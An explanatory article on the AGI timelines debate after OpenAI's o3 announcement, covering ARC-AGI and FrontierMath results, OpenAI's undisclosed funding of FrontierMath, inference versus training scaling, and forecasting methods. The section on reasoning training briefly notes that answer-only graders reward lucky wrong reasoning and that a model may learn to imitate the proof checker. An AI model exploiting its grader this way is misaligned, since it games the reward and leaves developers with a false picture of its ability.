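# The AGI timelines debate after OpenAI's o3 announcement, December 2024 to January 2025

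## The o3 announcement and what its benchmark scores measured

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, an AI model that scored well above any earlier model on tests of mathematics, programming and abstract puzzle-solving. Over the next six weeks, people argued on the forum LessWrong and elsewhere about whether artificial general intelligence was now only a few years away, and how fast AI would advance once it was close.

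Artificial general intelligence (AGI), in the sense that matters for this argument, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or another AI milestone will arrive, and careful forecasters spread their probability over many dates. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, and a fast takeoff is a short one. o3 is a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. The computation a model uses while answering is called inference compute, to distinguish it from the computation used in training.

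Many people in late 2024 thought progress was slowing. The labs had made most of their gains by training bigger models on more text, and people had begun to discuss a "data wall", the prospect that new human writing would run out. In the comments on *o3*, a LessWrong post that collected the day's news, one reader wrote that "scaling is over" had been a last hope of avoiding mass unemployment. Another guessed that OpenAI had shown the model early to counter the data-wall story.

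OpenAI announced o3 before the public could try it. The company published benchmark scores and said it planned to deploy o3 and a smaller model, o3-mini, "early next year". SiliconANGLE (2024) noted in *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores* that the company had not explained how o3 worked either. Nearly everyone who argued about o3 that winter was therefore relying on a few published scores.

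Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models* and the forum post *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress* report three scores that are fairly easy to interpret. o3 scored 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions on which human experts score about 70%. Its rating of 2727 on the competitive programming site Codeforces placed it roughly 175th in the world. It also fixed 71.7% of the real software issues in SWE-bench Verified, 22.8 percentage points more than o1, OpenAI's previous reasoning model. Most of the argument rested on o3's results on ARC-AGI-1 and FrontierMath, which need more explanation.

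### The ARC puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 is a collection of small visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet devised in 2019 to test whether a system can adapt to unfamiliar tasks. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, gives an example that o3 failed, in which the solver must draw a line between the single blue squares and turn blue any rectangle the line crosses. Most people see this rule at once, and two people who attempted the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

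ARC Prize, the nonprofit that Chollet co-founded to run the benchmark, publishes some of the puzzles and keeps others private. Contestants for its main prize must hand over their code, which runs offline so that nobody sees the private puzzles. OpenAI was not going to hand over o3, and testing a model on a company's own servers reveals the puzzles to that company. As the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, the organisers therefore set aside a "semi-private" set for commercial models.

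o3 sat 100 of these semi-private puzzles. With 6 attempts ("samples") at each puzzle it scored 75.7%, and with 1,024 attempts, about 172 times the compute, it scored 87.5%, as reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard chat model of 2024, had managed 5%, and o1 at most 32%. It had taken four years to get from GPT-3's 0% to that 5%.

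The token counts in the same table show how o3 used the extra compute. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) At the low-compute setting, o3 generated 33.5 million tokens over the 100 puzzles, or 335,000 per puzzle. At the high-compute setting, it generated 5.7 billion, or 57 million per puzzle. Both settings averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so at the high-compute setting o3 made more attempts at each puzzle, about a thousand, rather than longer ones. It generated 170 times as many tokens and scored 12 points higher.

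The runs were expensive, but estimates of their cost changed because OpenAI had not set a price for o3 at the time of the test. In December 2024, people quoted about $20 per puzzle for the cheap setting and less than $4,000 for the expensive one. Willison recorded a bill of $6,677 for running the cheap setting on the 400 public evaluation puzzles, or about $17 each. ARC Prize repriced its table twice in 2025, and at the latest rate of $80 per million tokens, the two settings cost about $27 and $4,560 per puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle, so o3 cost more than a human at any of these prices, though ARC Prize expected that to change quickly.

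One sceptical commenter on LessWrong argued that a program can solve many ARC puzzles by listing a huge number of candidate rules and checking each against the examples, and suspected from o3's token counts that it was doing something similar. Brute force beat the world champion at chess but failed in Go, where the possibilities multiply too fast. ARC's small grids seem closer to chess, while open-ended real-world problems seem at least as hard to search as Go. ARC Prize agreed with part of this. Simple enumeration had scored up to 50% years before, and by December 2024 a large ensemble of low-compute contest entries could score 81% on the private puzzles. But contestants had built those programs only for ARC, whereas the model that scored 75.7% with six attempts was the same one that did the mathematics and the programming. The brute-force objection weakens the 87.5% score as evidence of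 general ability much more than it weakens the 75.7%.

Another complaint was that o3 had practised on ARC puzzles. ARC Prize had labelled the model "tuned" because OpenAI said it had trained o3 on 75% of the public training set (300 of 400 puzzles). OpenAI gave ARC Prize no further detail. The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated :(* objected that this made o3's score incomparable with those of models that had not trained on the puzzles. OpenAI staff answered that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that they had done no extra fine-tuning for ARC on the final model. Defenders added that ARC Prize publishes the training set for this purpose, and that each test puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles should not help. The counterargument was that ARC puzzles resemble one another, as IQ-test items do, and that anyone gets better at IQ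 tests with practice.

"Cheated" is too strong for something the rules allow. The point about comparison is a good one, though, and the test that would have settled it was missing: ARC Prize had not run a version of o3 without the ARC training, and said it did not know how much of the performance came from that data. (Some commenters went further and suspected OpenAI of having saved the semi-private puzzles from earlier tests of its models and trained on them. They offered a motive but no evidence.)

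Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough" in adapting to new tasks, and wrote that no amount of extra compute would have got it out of GPT-4. He also wrote that o3 was not AGI, since it still failed some very easy puzzles. Even at the high-compute setting, it failed about 9% of the public evaluation set. A harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, was nearly ready, and early data suggested to him that o3 might score under 30% on it even at high compute, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI.

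### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote original, unpublished problems for it. The model submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often an integer. A program checks only the answer, so the score doesn't depend on whether the reasoning was sound. Earlier models had solved 2% of the problems. OpenAI reported 25.2% for o3.

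In OpenAI's chart, the bar for o3 had two shades, which OpenAI did not explain. The dark part reached about 7 or 8%, and the light part reached 25.2%. The piece *o3* interprets the dark part as the score from a single attempt, and guesses that the light part came from something like generating 128 answers and submitting the most common one. If that is right, the fairest comparison with the old 2% is 7 or 8%, which is a three- or fourfold increase rather than a twelvefold one.

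Then there was the matter of how hard the problems were. FrontierMath's reputation rested on remarks by eminent mathematicians such as Terence Tao, and those remarks turned out to concern only the hardest part of it. The problems came in three tiers:

- 25% were at the level of an undergraduate course or the International Mathematical Olympiad, the contest for school pupils;
- 50% were like the qualifying exams that graduate students take;
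- 25% were problems for an early-career researcher.

Even in the middle tier, some problems can reportedly be solved by anyone who knows the right specialist result. A score of 25.2% on this mix therefore does not show how o3 compares with research mathematicians. One commenter noticed that the score nearly equals the share of easy problems and concluded that o3 had probably solved only those. The match may be a coincidence, since the announcement did not break the score down by tier. Another commenter calculated that, on a test of around 290 problems, chance alone makes the score uncertain by about five percentage points in either direction. The comparison with earlier models still holds, because they solved almost none of the problems on the same kind of mix.

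### Who paid for FrontierMath

OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath from Epoch. The contract covered 300 problems, which OpenAI owns, and required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before naming the company publicly. Epoch asked before the November launch but did not receive permission until shortly before the o3 announcement, so the first versions of the FrontierMath paper did not mention OpenAI. A new version, published on 20 December, the day of the announcement, added one line thanking the company for its support.

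Few people noticed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark until January 2025, when a LessWrong post set out the timeline and reported that many of the contributing mathematicians had not known who was paying. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most believed that only Epoch would use them. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted the institute should have pushed harder to be open, "particularly with the mathematicians creating the problems". He confirmed that OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions, but said a verbal agreement barred it from training on them. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score was accurate, but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test on problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen.

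Epoch AI's formal reply, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, says that OpenAI had the problem statements and solutions for everything except a 50-problem holdout set. Epoch was still finalising that set, and OpenAI would receive only the problem statements for it. Epoch also concedes in the reply that its contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that *an* AI company was the sponsor. It had told only some of them.

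OpenAI's access could have inflated the score even if the company kept its promise not to train on the problems. A company that can run the test whenever it likes can compare many versions of a model and keep whatever raises the score. Several LessWrong commenters were most bothered by this possibility and by the thought that people who had hoped to build a warning system for dangerous AI had given one developer a private benchmark to optimize for.

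The best evidence on contamination is indirect and concerns a much later model. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares GPT-5.4 Pro's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI held with its results on problems whose solutions OpenAI did not hold. In the three original tiers, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI held and 42% of the others. In a harder fourth tier, which Epoch added later, it solved 25% and 55% respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. These results are mildly reassuring about OpenAI's habits but are weak evidence about what happened with o3 in 2024. Glazer's position that the o3 result was probably honest but had not been verified was about right in January 2025 and still is.

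### The o3 that people could use

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the one it announced in December 2024. OpenAI confirmed this to ARC Prize, which now calls the December version "o3-preview". ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released o3 had less inference compute, could take images as input, was tuned for chat and product use, and was not directly trained on ARC puzzles.

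The released o3 also scored lower than the version announced in December. On ARC-AGI-1 it got 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize declined to count the result because answers to easier puzzles tend to come back first. Epoch's own test of the released o3 on FrontierMath, published on 18 April, gave it about 10%. The trade press treated this as a gap between OpenAI's claim and the model's actual performance. Gülen (2025) ran the headline *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*, and Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, concluded that benchmark claims need closer scrutiny.

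The lesson is fair, but the retests do not show that the December numbers were false. Epoch's 10% is close to the dark part of OpenAI's bar, roughly as expected if the rest of the bar came from using far more compute per problem. Epoch's result therefore neither confirms nor refutes the 25.2%. The ARC retest also resolves only part of the dispute over training. A model with no direct ARC training reached 53% when ordinary chain-of-thought systems scored around 30%, so practice on the public puzzles cannot explain the whole advance. Because the retest changed the ARC training, the compute and the product tuning all at once, any of them could account for the remaining gap between 53% and 75.7%.

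ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. At least two members of the public had solved each puzzle in it, while the released o3 scored 1.9% at low reasoning effort and 2.9% at medium. Chollet had guessed that a stronger system with far more compute would score under 30%. The released model's scores don't cleanly test that guess, but they are in line with it and show an enormous gap between people and machines.

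Scores on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 have since risen. The leaderboard in ARC Prize's *Results* listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2 in June 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November. On ARC-AGI-1, the leading models are now tied at 98.5%, and Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scores 89.0%, slightly more than o3-preview did with 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. Scores have also risen in the offline contest, which excludes the big commercial models. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the results of 4 December 2026, with a top score of 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

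Models also nearly saturated FrontierMath, after errors in the benchmark were corrected. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of faulty problems at 42%. Epoch repaired 135 of them and dropped 12. Scores rose across the board, but the ranking of models stayed much the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Some of the answers that counted against o3 in December 2024 may therefore have been correct. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on Tier 4, a set of research-level problems that did not yet exist when o3 was tested.

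Chollet's criterion has also become harder to apply. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grids-and-rules format with small interactive environments in which the model has to discover both the rules and the goal. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% on it in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in another. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep in the standard set-up, while the other set-up also preserves its reasoning from one request to the next.

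## Whether reasoning training and inference compute could keep scaling

o3's scores were weak evidence about the next model. The larger claim that winter was that OpenAI had found a method it could keep scaling. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued this three days after the announcement, in a passage that appears in Willison's *101 posts tagged "llm-reasoning"*. He accepted that bigger models were gaining less than they used to, but wrote that scaling was continuing with techniques like o3's and that "if anything the curve has steepened".

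Developers could scale both the compute used for reasoning training and the compute used for each answer. People often conflated the two, though training is an upfront cost, while inference costs money each time the model answers.

### The training loop and OpenAI's two trends

Reasoning models learn by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. OpenAI has not published its exact recipe, but the general one goes like this:

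1. The developer picks a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a maths problem with a numerical answer or a coding task with tests.
2. The model writes many separate chains of thought, each ending in an answer.
3. The program checks each answer.
4. Chains that end in a right answer earn a reward.
5. An update to the model makes chains like the rewarded ones more likely, and the loop starts again on another problem.

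If the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and three succeed, the training update strengthens whatever those three did differently. If none succeed, there is nothing to strengthen, so the method did little for earlier models, whose reasoning went wrong within a few steps. The grading program checks only the answer, so a bad argument that reaches the right answer by luck gets the same reward as a sound one.

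When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on the AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American school students. One plotted accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used for thinking at test time. In both, each tenfold increase in compute raised accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. *Scaling inference* describes this logarithmic relationship for the second chart.

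Such a chart is easy to misread. OpenAI's charts had a logarithmic horizontal axis, so a straight line means that steady gains need exponentially growing compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, from January 2025, points out that most logarithmic charts have the logarithm on the vertical axis, where a straight line means exponential growth. OpenAI also left the numbers off the horizontal axis, so outsiders couldn't tell how much compute any particular gain had taken.

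Ordinary training on text also has diminishing returns of this kind, but it drove progress for years because the labs could afford several tenfold increases in compute in a row. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't defeat the case for scaling reasoning, which depended on how many more tenfold increases the labs could afford.

### What o3 did with the extra compute

In ARC Prize's report on the test, Chollet guessed that o3 works by search. He thinks of an older language model as a store of small programs. A prompt retrieves one and the model runs it, so the model fails when a task needs a program it has never stored. He suggested that o3 builds new programs out of old ones. In his account, each chain of thought is a program in plain English, and o3 searches through possible chains while a second model judges which look promising, somewhat as DeepMind's AlphaZero searches through possible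 moves in a board game. He saw two weaknesses. Nobody can run an English program and test the result as they can with code, so the second model may misjudge unfamiliar material. He also believed the system depended on chains of thought written by human experts.

Nat McAleese of OpenAI, quoted in *o3, Oh My*, described o1 as "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and o3 as the result of scaling that training further.

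The ARC token counts fit McAleese's account better. o3's attempts were the same length at both settings, so there is no sign that it searched deeper when given more compute. It still needed a way to choose among a thousand answers, and rumours in the comments on *o3* said that on ARC this was a simple majority vote. For Codeforces, OpenAI later described a learned scoring function that ranked o3's candidate solutions. That is quite close to Chollet's second model, so he may have been half right.

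Majority voting can make answers much more reliable when the model gives the right answer more often than any other. In one hypothetical puzzle, 30% of attempts give the right answer, 20% give the most common wrong answer, and the other half each give a different wrong answer. With six attempts, the vote picks the right answer only about 54% of the time (breaking ties at random), because the counts are so small that the most common wrong answer often ties or comes out ahead by luck. With 1,024 attempts, the expected count is 307 to 205, and the vote fails less than once in 100,000 tries. Extra attempts make the vote more likely to pick the model's most common answer, whether it is right or wrong, but they don't make the model better at the puzzle.

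One commenter saw the 1,024 attempts as evidence of brute force, because any single attempt must have had quite a low chance of success on the puzzles o3 solved only at the high setting. The example shows that the chance need not have been very low. It also suggests that much of the spending may have been unnecessary, since a hundred attempts would get this puzzle right about 92% of the time. OpenAI and ARC Prize tested nothing between six and 1,024 attempts, so outsiders can't tell at what point the gains leveled off.

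o3's score rose 11.8 points, from 75.7% to 87.5%, with 172 times the compute, or about 5.3 points per tenfold increase in compute. On the public puzzles, its score rose from 82.8% to 91.5% with about 86 times the tokens, or 4.5 points per tenfold increase in tokens.

Neither slope establishes a scaling law, because two points cannot show whether the relationship is a line, a curve or a step. The slope also has to change at some point, since scores cannot exceed 100% and the easier puzzles are solved first. If the line did continue, the last 12.5 points would need another 230-fold increase in compute, at a cost of around a million dollars per puzzle, which nobody was proposing.

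### Paying again for every question

The blogger Scott Alexander asked in the thread whether scaling inference compute meant anything more than spending more money and waiting longer on each prompt. He asked whether o4 would need a hundred supercomputers for ten hours.

One commenter thought the worry was largely justified. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over every later use, but it pays for inference again with every question. Since the gains are also logarithmic, the commenter did not expect inference compute to grow by as many orders of magnitude as training compute had. On this view, o4 and o5 would improve mostly by making better use of a given amount of thinking.

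One commenter replied that a developer can also spread the cost of inference by training on the results. The developer uses a lot of compute to find good answers with an expensive model, then trains a cheaper model to produce them directly, a technique called distillation. The commenter said the Chinese company DeepSeek had already done this by using its reasoning model R1 to train a conventional model, V3. The pseudonymous writer gwern developed the idea in a comment that Willison (2025) quoted on 16 January. The point of a model like o1, gwern wrote, is largely "to generate training data for the next model". When o1 reaches a right answer after many dead ends, gwern argued, OpenAI can remove the dead ends and train o3 on the steps that remain.

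Another reply was that some problems are worth the money, and that if no model can solve a problem with a modest amount of thinking, there is no cheaper option than using an enormous amount. The first commenter agreed that models would be used this way, but sparingly.

Commenters disagreed about how quickly o3's price would fall. One estimated from the ARC price that OpenAI had spent about $1 million on FrontierMath, or about $14,500 per correct answer, which is more than many mathematicians would charge. Another expected the cost to drop by orders of magnitude within months, because OpenAI had announced o3 before doing any work to make it efficient. The first commenter replied that neither GPT-4 nor AlphaZero had become a thousand times cheaper in five months.

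The outcome was in between. In ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best*, the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scores 60.8% at its high setting for $0.50 a puzzle. That is 30 to 400 times cheaper than the December version at its cheap setting, depending on the estimate used for December's cost, but the score is 15 points lower. Over two years the optimists did better, since even a small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, now beats o3's most expensive result. Distillation may be one reason, but better training methods and cheaper hardware would have the same effect.

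### Beyond problems a program can check

Even if reasoning training kept scaling, it might improve models only at mathematics and programming. Several people in the thread expected this. Thane Ruthenis, a LessWrong writer, said that o3 had barely changed their forecast. They had heard rumours in November 2023 about an OpenAI project called Q*, and had already expected the approach to "demolish well-posed math problems". Another sceptical comment cited o1, which was far ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mathematics but, by most users' impressions, no better at anything else. Bigger models trained on more text had tended to improve at everything together, but nobody had shown that reasoning training did the same.

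One reason to expect the gains to stay narrow is that rewarding a model for valid proofs may simply teach it to imitate the proof checker. No such checker exists for a business plan, so the skill would not carry over. In one commenter's toy example, a model's best two ideas have true qualities of 99.6 and 99.4, and the model estimates each quality with some error. If the error is around 0.5, its choice between them is close to random, but if the error is 0.05, it reliably picks the better one. A model with a small error can therefore make use of thousands of ideas, while one with a large error gains little after the first few. The commenter guessed that the error was tiny in mathematics, somewhat larger in programming, and thousands of times larger in fields without clear answers.

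People who expected broader gains replied that a language model could grade answers where no program can. One commenter noted that OpenAI already did something similar in its safety training for the o-series models, where a model compared each answer with written safety rules. An imperfect grader was apparently good enough to train on, at least for that purpose. They also argued that judgement learned on mathematics might carry over to other subjects by itself, although the comparison of o1 with Claude was not encouraging.

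The strongest reply came from a commenter who conceded the point about transfer but argued that OpenAI seemed to have a pipeline into which it could feed more checkable tasks and more compute. The commenter saw no clear reason why this should stop before "very superhuman performance" on such tasks, which would be "pretty spooky" even if nothing transferred, because much software and engineering work can be checked. Another commenter added that the developer would need a way to generate new problems automatically, because a fixed stock of human-written ones will run out.

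One person in the thread had a private test. About two years earlier, this commenter had written ten logic puzzles and resolved to "freak out" if language models solved them. Models had been stuck at one out of ten for a year, and o1 had hardly helped. Then DeepSeek's R1 solved two and OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high setting, solved three. The commenter was shocked, less by the count than by which puzzle R1 had solved and how it had argued, and now accepted that language models could do real step-by-step reasoning. A later comment separated three abilities, giving credit to Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI:

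- reasoning in steps at all;
- reasoning in steps that nobody can easily verify;
- inventing new concepts to think with.

The puzzles tested only the first. Ten puzzles are a tiny sample, but this is one of the few cases from that winter where someone wrote a test in advance, kept it out of the training data, and changed their mind after seeing the result.

Rafael Harth, an independent researcher, used the same kind of distinction in *10 year timelines remain unlikely despite DeepSeek and o3*. He acknowledged the progress on step-by-step reasoning but expected it to be slow from then on, perhaps one more reliable step every so many months. R1's tendency to recheck work it had already got right suggested to him that difficulty would grow exponentially with the length of an argument. One commenter instead attributed the rechecking to R1's training, which did not reward short answers. Another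 agreed with Harth about concepts, arguing that models can use addition and modular arithmetic, but that people developed those ideas over centuries and gave them to the models.

Harth thought that two or three years would mostly settle whether long reasoning was a single trick that would extend quickly once learned. It did extend quickly in mathematics, where OpenAI's models nearly saturated FrontierMath in under two years, which is too fast for one extra step every few months. But those problems have checkable answers, and so, in a way, do the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, so neither result is much evidence about the second and third abilities.

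### How quickly the next step could come

OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024, about three months before it announced o3. If it kept up that pace, it would make several more such advances in 2025.

A sceptical commenter called the interval between the o1 and o3 announcements an illusion. The Q* rumours suggested that OpenAI had a working prototype of o1 for about a year before releasing it, and it then worked on making o1 cheap enough to sell. It announced o3 almost straight from the laboratory. Because the two models were at different stages of development, the time between announcements is a misleading measure, though someone defended it on the grounds that a company is always working on its next model. *o3, Oh My* put the real gap at four or five months, because OpenAI had presumably finished safety testing on the early o1 by September and was only starting on o3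 in December. The releases were seven months apart.

The other limit was hardware. Nesov (2024), in *What o3 becomes by 2028*, argued that even ordinary training on text could still scale further. He estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations on 20,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and thought that the other labs had spent 2024 merely catching up with it. A commenter on *o3* estimated that building o3 had probably taken a computing system worth $1.5 to $5 billion, with 30,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's newer H100 chips. The commenter thought that after o3, investors would pay for systems worth $100 to $200 billion. That brought the forecast forward by a few years in scenarios where AI would have stalled with only $30 billion systems. Because this argument depends on how investors respond to o3, it would hold even if o3's method could not be improved much further.

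On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. *On DeepSeek's r1* judged it slightly worse than o1 but much cheaper, and noted that users could read its whole chain of thought. R1 scored 15.8% on ARC-AGI-1, well short of o1's best result. Still, a second company had made the method work within months of seeing o1, which made it hard to believe that the gains depended on some secret of OpenAI's. R1 was also relevant to one of Chollet's guesses, because its tendency to write "wait" and backtrack emerged during training, so a reasoning model did not need human experts to demonstrate each such move.

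### What later measurements found

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, from 2025, found the jump from o1 to o3 consistent with a tenfold increase in reasoning training compute every few months. That pace was possible only because reasoning training started as a small share of total training compute. If the pace continued, Epoch estimated, reasoning training would catch up with the largest training runs within perhaps a year, and would then grow only as fast as they did, about fourfold a year.

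Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies AI scaling, was more pessimistic in October 2025. He argued that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching a model to make good use of longer chains of thought. In one comparison, the training gave a small boost at a fixed chain length, and a much larger boost came from the chains it made possible, which were about 30 times longer. Users therefore have to pay for the longer chains to get most of the benefit. He also estimated that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. By his estimate, the labs had already scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training costs, but another millionfold increase would multiply those costs by about a million.

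Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* called Ord's framing useful but argued that he overstated both the dependence on long outputs and the poor returns to training. Users pay for every answer, but the price of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling. Others objected that Ord compared public models that differed in several ways at once, including the underlying model and the test settings, so his ratios might not hold for the next generation.

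Inference bills can also rise because models are doing bigger jobs, as *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues. A model that completes a day's programming will use more compute than one that fixes a single function, just as a person would charge more for the larger job. The higher cost is a concern only if it grows faster than the value of the work. Redwood concludes that most of the recent progress probably did not come from unsustainable increases in inference compute.

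*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares the two kinds of scaling most directly. In every release period it examines, scores stop rising once a model has used a certain number of tokens, and models with more training score higher at any inference budget. Inference compute can replace training compute up to a point, but a developer who cuts training compute tenfold needs about 25 times as much inference compute to make up for it. The substitution works worst for small models on long, hard tasks. In tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, GPT-4o levels off at tasks that take people about ten minutes, however many tokens it uses, while GPT-5 can do tasks that take people more than two hours. No amount of inference compute would have closed that gap, so any forecast that relied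 on o3's trend continuing was mostly a forecast about training.

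## How the scores were turned into dates for AGI

A forecaster who uses o3's scores to predict when AGI will arrive also needs a view of what AI still lacks and how long that will take to develop. Few of the people who announced short timelines that winter explained their views on either question.

### Forecasts before o3

Most AI researchers did not expect AGI soon. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI venues estimated when the chance of full automation would reach 50%. The median answer was 23 years for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and 92 years for automating every occupation. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast. At a 2024 workshop on the distance to AGI, 16.6% of 138 researchers chose "5 years or less" and 37% chose "20+ years".

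People who had spent hundreds of hours on the question disagreed almost as widely. In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from November 2023, three of them estimated how long it would take before AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years, Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave 13, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI gave 40.

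Kokotajlo and Cotra both started from compute, asking how much AGI would need and when someone could afford it. Kokotajlo's estimate of the requirement was a few orders of magnitude lower, partly because he expected that training on short tasks, with a little training on long ones, would be enough. For a few years, labs could get more compute by buying more of the available chips, but after that, spending more would help less because the chip industry itself would have to expand. Kokotajlo thought AGI would probably arrive before that point, and Cotra thought it would probably arrive after.

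Erdil said he would more or less agree with Cotra if he fully trusted this kind of model, but he gave it only a 50% chance of capturing most of what mattered. If it was wrong, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait. Much of the gap between Cotra's 13 years and Erdil's 40 therefore came from his doubt about the method, which a benchmark score could not easily remove.

The best-known case for short timelines was *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He extrapolated growth in compute and improvements in algorithms, and concluded that AGI by 2027 was plausible. He also discussed ways around the data wall and what he called "unhobbling", changes that let a model make better use of abilities it already has.

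### Sotala's question and Lifland's answer

On 23 December 2024, three days after the o3 announcement, the LessWrong writer Kaj Sotala asked for the strongest arguments that AGI was very close. He complained that people with timelines of five years or less mostly said they had thought about it a lot, that people at the AI companies believed it, or that it felt right given recent progress. Most reactions to o3 seemed to him to rest on the last reason. He found Aschenbrenner's chapter somewhat convincing, but thought it amounted to a list of further things to try. He wanted someone to name the limitations of current models and explain how developers would overcome them.

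Eli Lifland, a forecaster who was working with Kokotajlo, gave the most explicit answer. He called it "benchmarks + gaps", and it goes like this:

1. Choose an endpoint. Lifland's was AI that makes algorithmic progress about five times as fast as it would be without any AI newer than 2024. He thought this would take nearly full automation of research engineering (writing and running experiments), plus judgement about which experiments to run that matches the median researcher at an AGI company.
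2. Choose the most relevant benchmark. He used RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems from METR. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 matches a baseline set by human experts.
3. Extrapolate the scores. The best AI score at the end of 2024 was about 0.6, and Lifland gave roughly even odds that models would saturate the benchmark by the end of 2025.
4. List what a model that saturates RE-Bench still could not do. Lifland named four gaps: longer tasks, tasks with poorer feedback, large codebases, and working much more cheaply or quickly than people. He also allowed for gaps nobody had thought of.
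5. Estimate how long the gaps would take to close at the 2024 pace, then adjust for changes in compute and for help from AI along the way. Lifland thought a few years was plausible, which put the fivefold speed-up at the end of 2028 or possibly much earlier.
6. Add the time from there to AGI, perhaps a year or so.

Lifland said that the fifth step mattered most and was the one he was least sure about, since there was little data on how quickly models close such gaps. An invented schedule shows how much the AGI date depends on this step. Suppose models saturate RE-Bench at the end of 2025, three of the gaps take a year each to close and the fourth takes three years. If the labs work on all four at once, the speed-up comes when the slowest gap closes, at the end of 2028, and AGI follows a year later. Adding two years to one of the short gaps doesn't change that date, because it still closes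 no later than the slowest, but adding two years to the slowest delays AGI to the end of 2031. If the labs have to close the gaps one after another, adding two years to any of them delays AGI by two years, unless AI has sped up the research in the meantime.

### What the critics said

One commenter, writing in 2025, thought the method had an optimistic bias. They argued that labs can work directly on whatever they can measure and improve it using quick numerical feedback. The "gaps" are abilities left over because nobody can measure them well, so they should improve more slowly than benchmark scores. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, would have beaten the commenter in a coding contest but could not do their job unsupervised for even an hour. It seemed to lack something like taste or initiative. The commenter guessed that labs would not seriously try to fix this until about 2027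 or 2028, when it became clear that scaling and optimizing for benchmarks had not been enough.

Lifland partly addressed this worry. He expected his argument to become stronger as people built harder benchmarks and measured how quickly models were closing the gaps. He also accepted that if existing benchmarks were too far from AGI to be informative, forecasters would do better to study the one or two most important gaps directly, or to extrapolate something like revenue.

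Steven Byrnes objected that RE-Bench tasks are fairly straightforward engineering and do not test whether a model can invent new paradigms. If AGI needs a new paradigm, he argued, AI might automate the less important part of AI research and leave the important part to people. His example was belief propagation, a method for reasoning about probabilities that Judea Pearl published in 1982. Because the method needs so little computation that it could run on an abacus, Byrnes doubted that fast computers and automated engineers would have produced it sooner.

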